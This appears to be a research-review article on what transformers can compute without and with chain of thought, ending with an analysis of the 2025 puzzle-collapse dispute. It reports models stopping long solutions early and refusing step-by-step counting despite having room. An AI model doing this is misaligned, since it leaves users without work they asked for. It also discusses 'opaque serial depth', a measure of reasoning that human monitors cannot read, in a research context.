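Extra positions are useful only if training has taught the model to use them. On generated arithmetic problems, filler raised Opus 4.5 from 47% to 59% but gave GPT-4.1 no improvement. Greenblatt suggests that models start to benefit from repeated problems at a fairly sharp threshold of capability, and then gain a roughly constant amount, enough to handle problems that take a person about 1.3 times as long. Sensitivity to the wording and format of the prompt probably also plays some part. Filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic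 score from 53% to 32%, while repeating the problem raised it to 68%. The simple account that more positions mean more computation doesn't predict that difference.

### A careful prediction that failed

In January 2023, three years before these measurements, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. Gao turned the prediction into questions on Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet play money. For the first, *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought* by 2026, the model had to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. For a second, harder question, it had to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

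Gao's wording was unusually careful for a ceiling claim. It specified the resources (no chain of thought), the task (the exact questions) and the system (recognisably a transformer). The model could be trained with far more data and computing power than existed in 2023. Opinion on the outcome was divided for some time. Bettors put the chance of success at 49% in one snapshot of the market and at 90% in a later one, shortly before the deadline.

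Greenblatt's tests clearly contradicted Gao on the first question. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the correct sum, 92 + 76 = 168, in all 128 attempts. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also got it right every time when the prompt contained ten worked examples or repeated the problem. The evidence on the second question is weaker. Gemini 3 Pro correctly named the element as lead 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never did. Greenblatt concluded that both questions should count as a yes.

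Greenblatt also tried many other questions of each kind. On sums of two facts, Opus 4.5 scored 86% and Gemini 3 Pro 89%, each with its best prompt. When asked to name the element that matches a sum, they scored 7% and 36%. A model can look up the two facts in a sum at the same time, but it has to add them before it can look up the element. Gao was therefore right that models would find it hard to combine facts in sequence, and they still had some difficulty with this in early 2026.

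This failure came from misjudging how much a later transformer could do in a single pass. Confusing a forward pass with a whole system can't explain it, because Gao had written the condition into the question and the models succeeded under that condition. The TC0 theorem was no help in making that judgment, since it doesn't apply to the sum of two particular numbers.

### Two hops in newly trained models

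Training a large network on a lot of text doesn't automatically produce single-pass reasoning. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025; full write-up November 2026) trained 64 models from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters each, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. In one test, the model is given the birth years of three people, told that three others were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. The prompt contains all the facts in seven short sentences, so the model has nothing to recall. Guessing among the three years succeeds a third of the time.

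Almost every model stayed within five points of guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text into the prompt. These models have 32 layers, and the task needs very few. Guo, Zhu and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on two-hop problems that included distracting statements (*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, 2025). Its accuracy stayed at chance for a long time, then jumped to 100%.

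Allen-Zhu concludes that ordinary web text contains too little of this kind of reasoning to teach it early, and recommends adding simple two-hop examples well before the first trillion tokens. The finding is compatible with Opus 4.5's perfect two-hop scores on facts in the prompt, since Opus 4.5 is a much more capable commercial model and, unlike the models in the study, has been trained beyond the initial stage. We can't tell from this comparison which difference matters most.

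### What is fixed and what moves

Every transformer that answers immediately is limited in how many steps it can compute in sequence. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* sets out a way to measure this limit, building on a definition by researchers at Google DeepMind. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a token in a chain of thought. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers limits this path, so neither training nor filler tokens can lengthen it.

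Trained models now achieve much more within the bound than they used to. The best two-hop score in Greenblatt's data rose from about 10% for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks and models up to GPT-5.5 to estimate how long a person typically takes on the tasks that a model gets right half the time without a chain of thought. That time has been doubling roughly once a year, with estimates for different subjects ranging from 246 to 387 days. An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning, found a doubling time of 182 days. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

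## What do written steps add, and how many does a problem need?

A model that writes a chain of thought runs its layers once for every token instead of once for the whole question. Theorists can determine fairly precisely how much this adds by comparing a transformer that writes t tokens with an ordinary computer that runs for t steps. For some problems, they can also prove a minimum chain length under certain assumptions about the transformer.

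### How a transformer can imitate a computer

A Turing machine has a tape of cells, a head positioned over one cell, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head. The rule for that symbol and the machine's current state determines which symbol it writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next. A transformer can't imitate this process directly, because it can only add tokens to the end of its text, not change earlier ones.

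Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, got around this with a log of changes. Each token that their transformer writes records one step of the machine: the symbol it wrote, the head's move and the new state. To write the next token, the transformer has to find out which symbol is under the head now. It does this in a single forward pass:

1. An attention step adds up all the moves so far, with +1 for right and −1 for left, which gives the head's current position.
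2. A later attention step finds the most recent time that the head stood on that cell, and copies the symbol that the machine wrote there. If the head has never been there, the cell still holds its original content.
3. A feed-forward step looks up the rule for this symbol and the current state, and the network writes the result as the next token.

Suppose the head starts on cell 0 and moves right, right and left. It is now back on cell 1, which it last visited at the machine's second step, so the token for that step contains the symbol it needs.

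Positions are hard to match directly because attention computes averages. After i tokens, the network has the head's position h only as h/i, so the same cell has a different number at every step. Merrill and Sabharwal used layer normalisation, a rescaling that transformers already perform, to turn the pair (h/i, 1/i) into a vector that depends only on h. Two such vectors are identical exactly when their positions are the same, so attention can find the match.

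A machine that runs for t steps therefore needs t tokens, plus those for the answer. The proof assumes attention that puts all its weight on the best-matching positions, a small change to how layers normalise their inputs, and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. It shows that suitable parameters exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find them.

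### How the number of steps matters

Write n for the length of the input. Let TIME(t(n)) be the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps proportional to t(n), and CoT(t(n)) the class that a fixed transformer can solve by writing a number of tokens proportional to t(n). The simulation shows that everything in TIME(t(n)) is also in CoT(t(n)). A Turing machine can imitate a transformer too, but less efficiently, because each new token can draw on all the earlier ones. Leaving out logarithmic factors,

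TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(n² + t(n)²).

The table shows what transformers can solve with chains of different lengths.

| Tokens written | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that requires tracking a fixed number of states, such as the cups, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
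| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, so a logarithmic chain is very short. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a model with such a chain can solve only problems that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory, and Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a tighter result that keeps it within TC0. A chain this short adds little because, with a fixed vocabulary, the number of possible chains grows only as a power of n. A circuit of fixed depth can therefore check all of them at once and pick out the one the model would have written.

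With a linear chain, a transformer can solve inherently serial problems that it can't solve in a single pass, assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. With a polynomial chain, it can solve any problem that has a polynomial-time algorithm, although a chain of n² tokens is already a million tokens long for an input of 1,000. Unless P = NP, it still can't solve every instance of an NP-hard problem, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, with a chain of polynomial length.

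### The cups with one line per swap

The five cups can be arranged in 120 ways, so following them means tracking 120 states. If the vocabulary had one token for each arrangement, n swaps would take n tokens. At each step, attention would fetch the last arrangement and the next swap from the text, and a feed-forward layer would combine them. If each arrangement took ten tokens to write instead, the chain would be ten times as long but no harder to write.

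He and colleagues trained small transformers to do this with the set of 60 rearrangements. When the networks wrote the running result after every rearrangement, they always answered correctly on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements. The researchers then replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a template before the network answered. Accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from random guessing.

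The networks did no better than guessing when their training chains contained only every k-th result, with k above 1. He and colleagues conclude that a chain helps only if its length grows with the input. But a chain with every second result also grows with the input. Their four-layer networks had followed about 30 rearrangements in a single pass when training supplied the running result at every position, so four layers are clearly enough to combine two. The failure therefore probably reflects a limit in what the networks learned.

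Much larger models can also fail at this, even with plenty of room to write out the steps. When the researchers posed the problem in words, Qwen3-32B with its full chain of thought scored 62% on problems with four rearrangements and 29% on those with eight. It never scored above 7.5% on problems with more than eight, although twelve correct lines would have been enough to solve one with twelve.

He and colleagues ran a similar test on mathematics. They let four open-weight reasoning models finish their chains, replaced the chains with filler and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. Shuffling the sentences of a chain barely lowered accuracy, because the model only had to find the sentence that stated the answer.

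Cutting the chain short shows the effect of a smaller token budget. With only the first 25%, 50% and 75% of its chain, Qwen3-32B scored 13%, 33% and 60% on the AIME problems. These scores are close to the share of problems whose answer had already appeared by that point. They may overstate how much the model depends on writing, since a model trained to answer immediately might do better.

### The hierarchy theorem

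Does a larger budget always allow a model to solve more problems, or is there a point where extra tokens stop helping? Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that there is no such point. For any reasonable budget r(n) of at least n tokens and any ε > 0,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε)).

The symbol ⊊ means that the larger class contains every problem in the smaller one and at least one more. For example, with r(n) = n and ε = 0.01, some problem is solvable with n^1.01 tokens but not with n.

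The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. It shows that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have substantially more time. Because transformers and Turing machines can simulate each other, the theorem gives a coarse result about tokens. A Turing machine can solve every problem in CoT(t(n)) within t(n)³ steps. It can solve more problems in t(n)⁹ steps, and a transformer can simulate those steps with t(n)⁹ tokens. Transformers can therefore solve more problems with t(n)⁹ tokens than with t(n). If t(n) = n and the input is 1,000 tokens long, the result compares a chain of 1,000 tokens with one of 10²⁷.

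Le and colleagues sharpened this with padding, a standard technique in complexity theory. Suppose, for contradiction, that n tokens are enough to solve every problem that n² tokens can solve. Take any problem that a transformer can solve with n³ tokens, and pad every input with meaningless symbols from length n to length N = n^1.5. Since n³ = N², a transformer can solve the padded problem with N² tokens. By the assumption, another transformer can solve it with N tokens, which is only n^1.5.

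Given the original, unpadded input, a transformer can write the padding itself, which takes about n^1.5 tokens, and then run the fast method, which takes about as many again. The total is less than n² for large inputs, so by the assumption n tokens are enough. Anything solvable with n³ tokens is therefore solvable with n. Repeating the argument extends this to n⁵ and then to n⁹, which contradicts the coarse result. For ε = 0.01 the argument takes ten rounds instead of three. Most of the technical work goes into showing that a transformer can write the padding and ignore it at the right moments.

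The theorem shows that the token budget is a resource in the same sense as a computer's running time. However fast the budget grows with the input, some problem needs a slightly larger one. This holds for every choice of parameters and doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. A fixed cap, such as 128,000 tokens, will eventually be too small for any problem whose shortest chain keeps growing with the input. Raising the cap increases the input size at which this happens.

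The theorem is much less informative about everyday tasks. The extra problems come from an abstract argument, and nobody has to solve them in practice. The theorem also ignores constant factors, so it doesn't show how much a model gains when its developer doubles the output cap. Budgets smaller than n are still an open case, though Le and colleagues expect the same pattern.

### Minimum chain lengths for particular problems

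Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved minimum chain-of-thought lengths for several problems. They studied transformers in which each attention head looks at exactly one position at a time. The chain must grow at least in proportion to n to find the parity of n bits, the median of n numbers, or the middle digit of the product of two n-digit binary numbers. To decide whether a path connects two points in a directed graph, it must grow at least in proportion to |E| log |V|, where |E| is the number of connections and |V| the number of points.

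The proof fixes some of the input bits so that they attract all the attention heads. Each token in the chain can then depend on only a limited number of the remaining bits. If the chain grows more slowly than the input, some bits have no influence on the answer, even though parity depends on every bit.

These bounds are close to the best possible. School multiplication of two numbers with n binary digits takes about n² steps, but Amiri and colleagues used the Fourier transform to construct a chain whose length is proportional to n log n. For numbers with 1,000 binary digits, this reduces the chain from about a million steps to about ten thousand, ignoring constant factors. They also trained transformers on parity with up to 500 bits. The transformers succeeded if the chain listed at least every third running result, and failed if it listed fewer.

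How far such bounds apply to real models is uncertain, because their attention can spread over many positions. Parity is in TC0, so in theory a wide enough transformer with this softer attention can compute it without a chain. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some other kind of attention would allow much shorter chains that training can find.

In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) used the BAPO, the model of limited attention described earlier, and obtained a different list. They proved that the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input for three tasks: deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, finding matching triplets of numbers, and graph reachability. Parity needs no chain in this model, because a single bit can carry the parity of the earlier part of the text to the later part, so the two theories disagree about parity. A minimum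 length proved in either theory is only a hypothesis about trained models until someone tests it.

The BAPO also can't show that any yes-or-no problem needs more than about n tokens. It allows unlimited computation on either side of its narrow channel, so a model that has copied out its input once can solve any problem, even an uncomputable one. Some problems that need a chain need only a short one. If each entry in a list gives the number of another entry, following k of these references takes k tokens, however long the list is.

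Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on their three tasks, with inputs of up to about 100 items. When they switched its reasoning off, accuracy soon fell to chance. With reasoning on, accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size. This fits the bounds, but a model can use more tokens than it needs.

In a more direct test, the researchers switched off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and told it to reason in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On the largest triplet and reachability problems, 200 words raised accuracy to nearly perfect, while 50 or 100 words gave only part of that improvement. The model did badly at counting 1s and 0s even though it had enough room to count, because it often refused to count step by step or jumped straight to a wrong total.

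### One long chain or many short ones

The same amount of inference compute can produce one long chain of written steps or many short ones. Short chains use less compute per token, because each new token has less earlier text to attend to. But on some problems, no realistic number of short chains can replace a long one.

Mirtaheri and colleagues showed this with bridge graphs, each of which is a row of d junctions. Two routes lead from each junction to the next, one of length l and one of length 2l, and a solver at the junction can't tell which is shorter. The solver starts at one end and must decide which of two given points lies at the other end. The wrong point belongs to an identical but separate graph. The shortest path has length ld, but a solver that picks its routes at random needs about 1.5ld steps on average. If it runs out of steps before reaching the end, it has to guess.

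With 400 junctions, the paper's bounds imply that a chain of 1.2ld steps beats a coin flip by at most about six in a million, and a chain of 2.4ld steps succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. A majority vote among the shorter chains would need about a billion attempts to reach two-thirds accuracy, and the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

This is a theorem about a simplified model of reasoning, in which each step reveals only the neighbours of one point the solver has already found. A step of a real transformer might reveal points further away. Still, Mirtaheri and colleagues found the same pattern in a small transformer trained on these graphs and in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. Within a range of chain lengths, both models needed many more attempts to make up for a slightly shorter chain.

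### Loops and hidden steps

A model can also take serial steps without writing readable text. Looped transformers rerun their layers, while Coconut feeds the model's final internal state back in as the next input, in place of a token. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compared both methods with ordinary chain of thought by treating a calculation as a network of small operations.

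A chain of thought can carry out the operations one at a time, so it uses tokens in proportion to the number of operations. A loop can carry out many operations at once, so it needs only as many rounds as there are steps in the longest sequence of dependent operations. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 1,023 additions but only ten rounds. Combining 6,400 swaps of the cups in pairs would take 13 rounds, compared with 6,400 written lines.

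Despite this saving, each round of a loop processes the whole text again, and in Xu and Sato's proof the model's size grows with the number of operations. The number of rounds also has to grow with the size of the problem, since any fixed number amounts to a circuit of fixed depth. When the model picks its tokens at random, chains can run randomised algorithms. Under certain assumptions, this lets a model estimate quantities that a loop without randomness can't, such as the number of solutions to some sets of constraints.

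### Working past one context window

The context window limits how much a model can remember. If old tokens drop out of the window as new ones arrive, the model can still take far more steps than it can hold at once. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that a transformer working this way, with a window of length s(n), can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to s(n).

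Summaries are another way to free up room. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that the text between two summaries only has to be about as long as the memory the calculation uses. Summaries don't reduce the total number of tokens, which still grows with the running time. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a related scheme, PENCIL, which erases intermediate steps and achieves a similar saving.

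The cups suit this approach well because the model only has to remember five labels. At ten tokens a line, a million swaps take 10 million tokens. That is about ten times the context windows that Anthropic and OpenAI list for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, and nearly 80 times the 128,000 tokens that either model can write in one output. The model could finish in about 80 outputs if each one started from the last arrangement and the next batch of swaps. Searching a huge maze is harder to divide because the model has to remember where it has already been, and that list can grow too long for any summary to hold.

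Agent systems manage this with ordinary software around the model. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, note that three programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, have commands that replace earlier text with a shorter summary. They argue that how the software manages text largely determines what the whole system can compute. With a fixed model and a fixed window, summaries alone provide only a fixed amount of memory, because everything the model carries forward has to fit in the window. If the software instead keeps the text in a queue, moves the window along it and adds each new token at the end, memory grows in proportion to the input.

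Many systems also let the model save notes in external storage and fetch them later, so its memory can grow well beyond the context window. If the model can also run programs, the system can compute anything a computer can, however weak the model is.

A system with several agents has several context windows. The agents can work on the cups in parallel. Each one works out the joint effect of its own batch of swaps, without knowing where the cups stood beforehand, and one agent then combines the 80 or so results. Some procedures can't be split this way. If the task is to put a number through the same scrambling function a million times, each agent has to wait for the previous one's result.

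## Did an output limit cause the puzzle collapses reported in 2025?

In June 2025, six Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which became one of the best-known claims of a ceiling on reasoning models. They gave the models puzzles of increasing size and reported that accuracy fell to zero past a certain point, although the models mostly had plenty of their token budget left. Critics soon objected that some of the puzzles had solutions too long to fit in that budget and that others had no solution. Both objections were correct, and the team dropped those puzzles in a revised version that November. Most of the collapse remained because it started at much smaller sizes.

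### The four puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of N disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space have to swap sides, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

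The team mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which write a chain of thought, and compared them with versions that do not. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens and had no tools. The researchers analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer count as wrong.

On small puzzles, the models without a chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones. Giving both kinds the same total number of tokens, spread over repeated attempts, did not change this pattern. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves, and the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255. They also collapsed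 on puzzles with much shorter solutions, at 24 moves in Checker Jumping and 11 crossings in River Crossing.

As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Near the point of collapse, the chains became shorter, most clearly in OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that this reflected an inherent limit on how far such models can scale up their reasoning.

The researchers also put a solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, expecting that following a method would be much easier than finding one. Accuracy did not improve on either. For the Tower of Hanoi, the algorithm was the standard recursive one, so the result suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the steps. The Checker Jumping result is much weaker evidence of this, because the algorithm there is to try every possible move and go back after a dead end, so a model that follows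 it still has to do the whole search.

### How many disks fit in 64,000 tokens

The table shows how many tokens it takes to write out the shortest Hanoi solution once, at 10 tokens a move (the critics' estimate) and at about 25 (the count for Claude models from *Lost in Context*).

| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 10 a move | Tokens at 25 a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 3,175 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 6,375 |
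| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 25,575 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 51,175 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 102,375 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 204,775 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 819,175 |

At 10 tokens a move, the budget allows solutions for up to 12 disks. Even at 8 tokens a move, a lower estimate from other critics, a 13-disk solution takes 65,528 tokens, slightly over the budget. A model that reasoned perfectly would also have scored zero at 13 disks or more, so those scores show only a token-budget limit.

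The real limit may have been lower, because the chain of thought uses the same budget. Models were prompted to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their thinking. A model that wrote the list once in its thinking and once in its answer had room for at most 11 disks at 10 tokens a move, or 10 disks at 25. The revised paper still includes puzzles with up to 12 disks, so the budget may also explain some of the failures it reports, especially Claude's.

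The token budget cannot explain a collapse at eight disks. Even at 25 tokens a move, writing that solution twice takes 12,750 tokens, about a fifth of the 64,000 the models had. A bigger budget helps little with large stacks, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Doubling the budget to 128,000 tokens makes room for about one more disk.

### The published comment

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus. It mainly argued that the models had run out of output tokens. The first version assumed that a model repeats the complete list of moves so far after every move. For M moves at 10 tokens each, that takes 10 × M(M + 1)/2 tokens, or about 20,000 for six disks and 81,000 for seven. The budget would then run out at seven disks, almost exactly where the collapse began.

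Models do not write their solutions this way. After readers pointed this out, Lawsen replaced the formula with 10 × (2^N − 1) plus a fixed overhead. The corrected comment puts the largest puzzle that fits within the output limit at "12–13" disks, although 13 disks would exceed the limit by its own formula. Lawsen also acknowledges in it that most models collapsed well before this limit, which removes the main support for the original argument.

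The corrected version instead suggests that models cut long answers short. It quotes a model that stopped partway through a Tower of Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long". If this happened in the Apple tests, the models stopped even though they had room to continue, and the failure is a learned-behaviour limit, which better training or a different prompt might remove.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no success rates and notes in a footnote that the budget did not allow enough trials for a strong statistical result. Even a perfect score would show only that the models know the method, since the program is a standard exercise a few lines long. Shojaee and colleagues had already found that supplying the method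 made no difference. The two results are consistent if the models knew how to solve the puzzle but did not reliably write out every step.

Another criticism concerned the Blocks World prompt, which Lawsen quotes as asking for the minimum sequence of moves. The shortest sequence is much harder to find than a merely valid one, although the simulator accepted either. The prompt in the revised paper asks only for a sequence of moves.

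The Decoder reported that Lawsen later said the comment was a joke full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as calling it "obvious satire" that readers had taken for serious work. Other researchers cited it anyway. Its two sound points, about the largest Hanoi puzzles and the impossible river crossings, are easy to check and hold whether or not Lawsen meant them seriously.

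### What the early errors show

In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models went wrong long before they could have run out of tokens. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. With ten disks, it came around move 100 of 1,023. This is good evidence that the models had not reached the output cap, but it doesn't show that they were working out each move as well as they could. When a solution takes a thousand moves, its length may lead a model to list moves without working them out carefully, which would also produce early errors.

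One of the paper's own observations suggests that something like this happened. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Moving 12 disks to the third peg requires first moving 11 to the second peg, and before that 10 to the third, so the shortest 12-disk solution begins with the full 1,023-move solution for 10 disks. Claude therefore failed at 12 disks on moves it had written correctly at 10. The extra disks don't make those moves harder, so unless the difference was chance, the size of the puzzle must have changed how the model approached it.

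The team also tested whether random errors caused the collapse. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score. With normal sampling, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine disks. At temperature zero, it already failed completely at eight. Random choice was therefore not the main cause, though a model can still make mistakes at temperature zero if it scores the wrong token highest.

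### Solving the puzzle in short pieces

If long answers caused the collapses, asking for only a few moves at a time should prevent them. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, using Gemini 2.5 Pro on three to ten disks with ten trials at each size. Each request gave the model the current position and asked for a fixed number of further moves, so no single answer had to be long. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks.

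This is the strongest evidence against the output-limit explanation. The new format makes the task harder in one way, because the model has to work out what to do next from the middle of a solution, without seeing the earlier moves. But it can do this by considering the disks one at a time from the largest down, so eight disks require only a short chain of thought.

Two copies of Gemini that took turns and shared a memory did even worse, with problems starting at four disks. They kept making legal moves but returned to earlier positions without reaching the goal. Their token use stayed high on the hard puzzles instead of dropping, but the extra output didn't help them find a solution.

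In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) went further and had software track the disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made one move at a time, and the software blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models could also see all their previous moves. They collapsed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and often got stuck in loops. With eight disks, when they returned to a position, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time.

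No output in this study reached the cap of 30,000 tokens, so the cap did not affect the results. The study used Lawsen's abandoned quadratic formula to estimate the largest solvable puzzle, but its results do not depend on that estimate. A more serious weakness is that Su and colleagues ran each test only once. They also used the interactive set-up only with models that had reasoning mode off, so the results may not apply to reasoning models.

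*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) showed with a 20-disk puzzle that asking for one move at a time can work if the prompt also supplies a simple rule for choosing the move. The rule alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. A model that knows the previous move and the current position can follow this rule without planning. A system built from language models therefore faces no in-principle limit on the Tower of Hanoi, even at more than a million moves.

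### Impossible and possible river crossings

In the original River Crossing tests, the boat held three people for all puzzles with more than three pairs. With a boat that size, puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution. The study counted every answer to these puzzles as a failure, so the zero scores on them are a grading error.

Lawsen argued that models had received these zeros for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible. Lawsen's comment gives no evidence of this, and a model can call a puzzle impossible for bad reasons. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, found that OpenAI's o4-mini without tools sometimes called solvable puzzles "logically impossible" after failing to find an answer.

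The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and the models still mostly collapsed at three pairs. An output limit cannot explain this, because the three-pair solution takes only 11 crossings and the first mistake could come as early as the fourth. In one chain of thought from the paper, about a puzzle with only two pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet applied the rule about actors and agents inconsistently. It rejected legal crossings as violations, then missed a real violation in its final plan and declared the plan correct.

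The models could make a hundred correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but only a few in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. They add that the search space for 11 crossings is far smaller than for 255 Hanoi moves. But the size of the search space matters only if the solver has to search. As Lawsen points out, each Hanoi move follows easily from a known rule, whereas River Crossing requires trying out combinations.

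Results from Gemini 2.5 Pro support Lawsen on this point. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the model only on solvable river crossings, ten times each. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs when the boat held three. When the boat held four, the model reliably solved the puzzle even with 100 pairs.

The larger boat allows a simple method in which two complete pairs cross and one pair returns, until everyone is across. No actor is ever without their own agent, so the solver never has to check for conflicts. For N pairs this takes 2N − 3 crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs. Gemini could easily write a solution of about that length, yet it failed on the 255-move Tower of Hanoi even when it only had to write a few moves at a time, so length alone doesn't predict where a model will fail.

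Gemini also had little trouble with the two-person boat, which the Apple team had used for three pairs. The collapse at 11 crossings probably reflected a limit of the models the team chose, not of reasoning models in general.

### The dispute over tools

Any current chatbot that can run code can solve these puzzles by writing a short program. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to test how models reason. Programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data already, so running one would reveal little. They compare using tools here to a student wanting to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and is testing understanding.

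Khan and colleagues at Pfizer replied that banning tools forces a model to write out thousands of steps that any sensible problem-solver would leave to a computer. When they gave OpenAI's o4-mini and the older GPT-4o access to Python, both could solve the river puzzles with up to five pairs, usually by having a program search through all the positions. This search takes almost no time, because five pairs and a boat have only about 2,000 possible arrangements.

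With 20 pairs and a boat for four, there are about two trillion arrangements, too many for a complete search to be practical. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty shortcut and accepted the program's wrong answer. The first plan from o4-mini was also wrong, but the model tested it in a simulation, where it failed, and then switched to moving complete pairs.

Khan and colleagues present these as case studies and give no success rates. They also overstate the need for tools, since Gemini 2.5 Pro later solved a puzzle five times as large without any. But the o4-mini case does answer one argument from Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, who had asked how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. Without tools, o4-mini failed at five pairs, yet with them it wrote and corrected a program that handled 20, so carrying out steps by hand and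 writing a program to do so are partly separate skills.

Whether a test should allow tools depends on which system the ceiling claim describes. Excluding them makes sense when testing what a model can do by writing text alone. But *The Illusion of Thinking* also concludes that "current approaches" may face fundamental barriers to reasoning that generalises. Those approaches include systems that can run code, which the study did not test.

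### Newer models on the same puzzles

The April 2026 study *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* included three of the four puzzles and tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside newer models. On River Crossing, Claude and most of the others often failed from the second difficulty level on, while GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained reliable at much higher levels. GPT-5 Pro also got furthest in Checker Jumping, although every model had failed by the fifth or sixth level. Models collapsed at different points, as we would expect from a learned-behaviour limit.

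At the fourth level of the Hanoi puzzle, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded. GPT-5 Pro failed, although it had the best overall score, at about 80%. The study reports these results by level, not by number of disks, so they can't be compared directly with the collapse at eight disks.

The study also repeats a problem from the original dispute. It set the token budget high enough for the easier levels but did not raise it for the harder ones. It counted an answer as a "collapse" if the model did not produce a complete, readable solution within that budget. The label would be the same whether the model ran out of tokens, stopped early or tracked the disks incorrectly. The results at the highest levels therefore can't show whether the budget caused the collapses.

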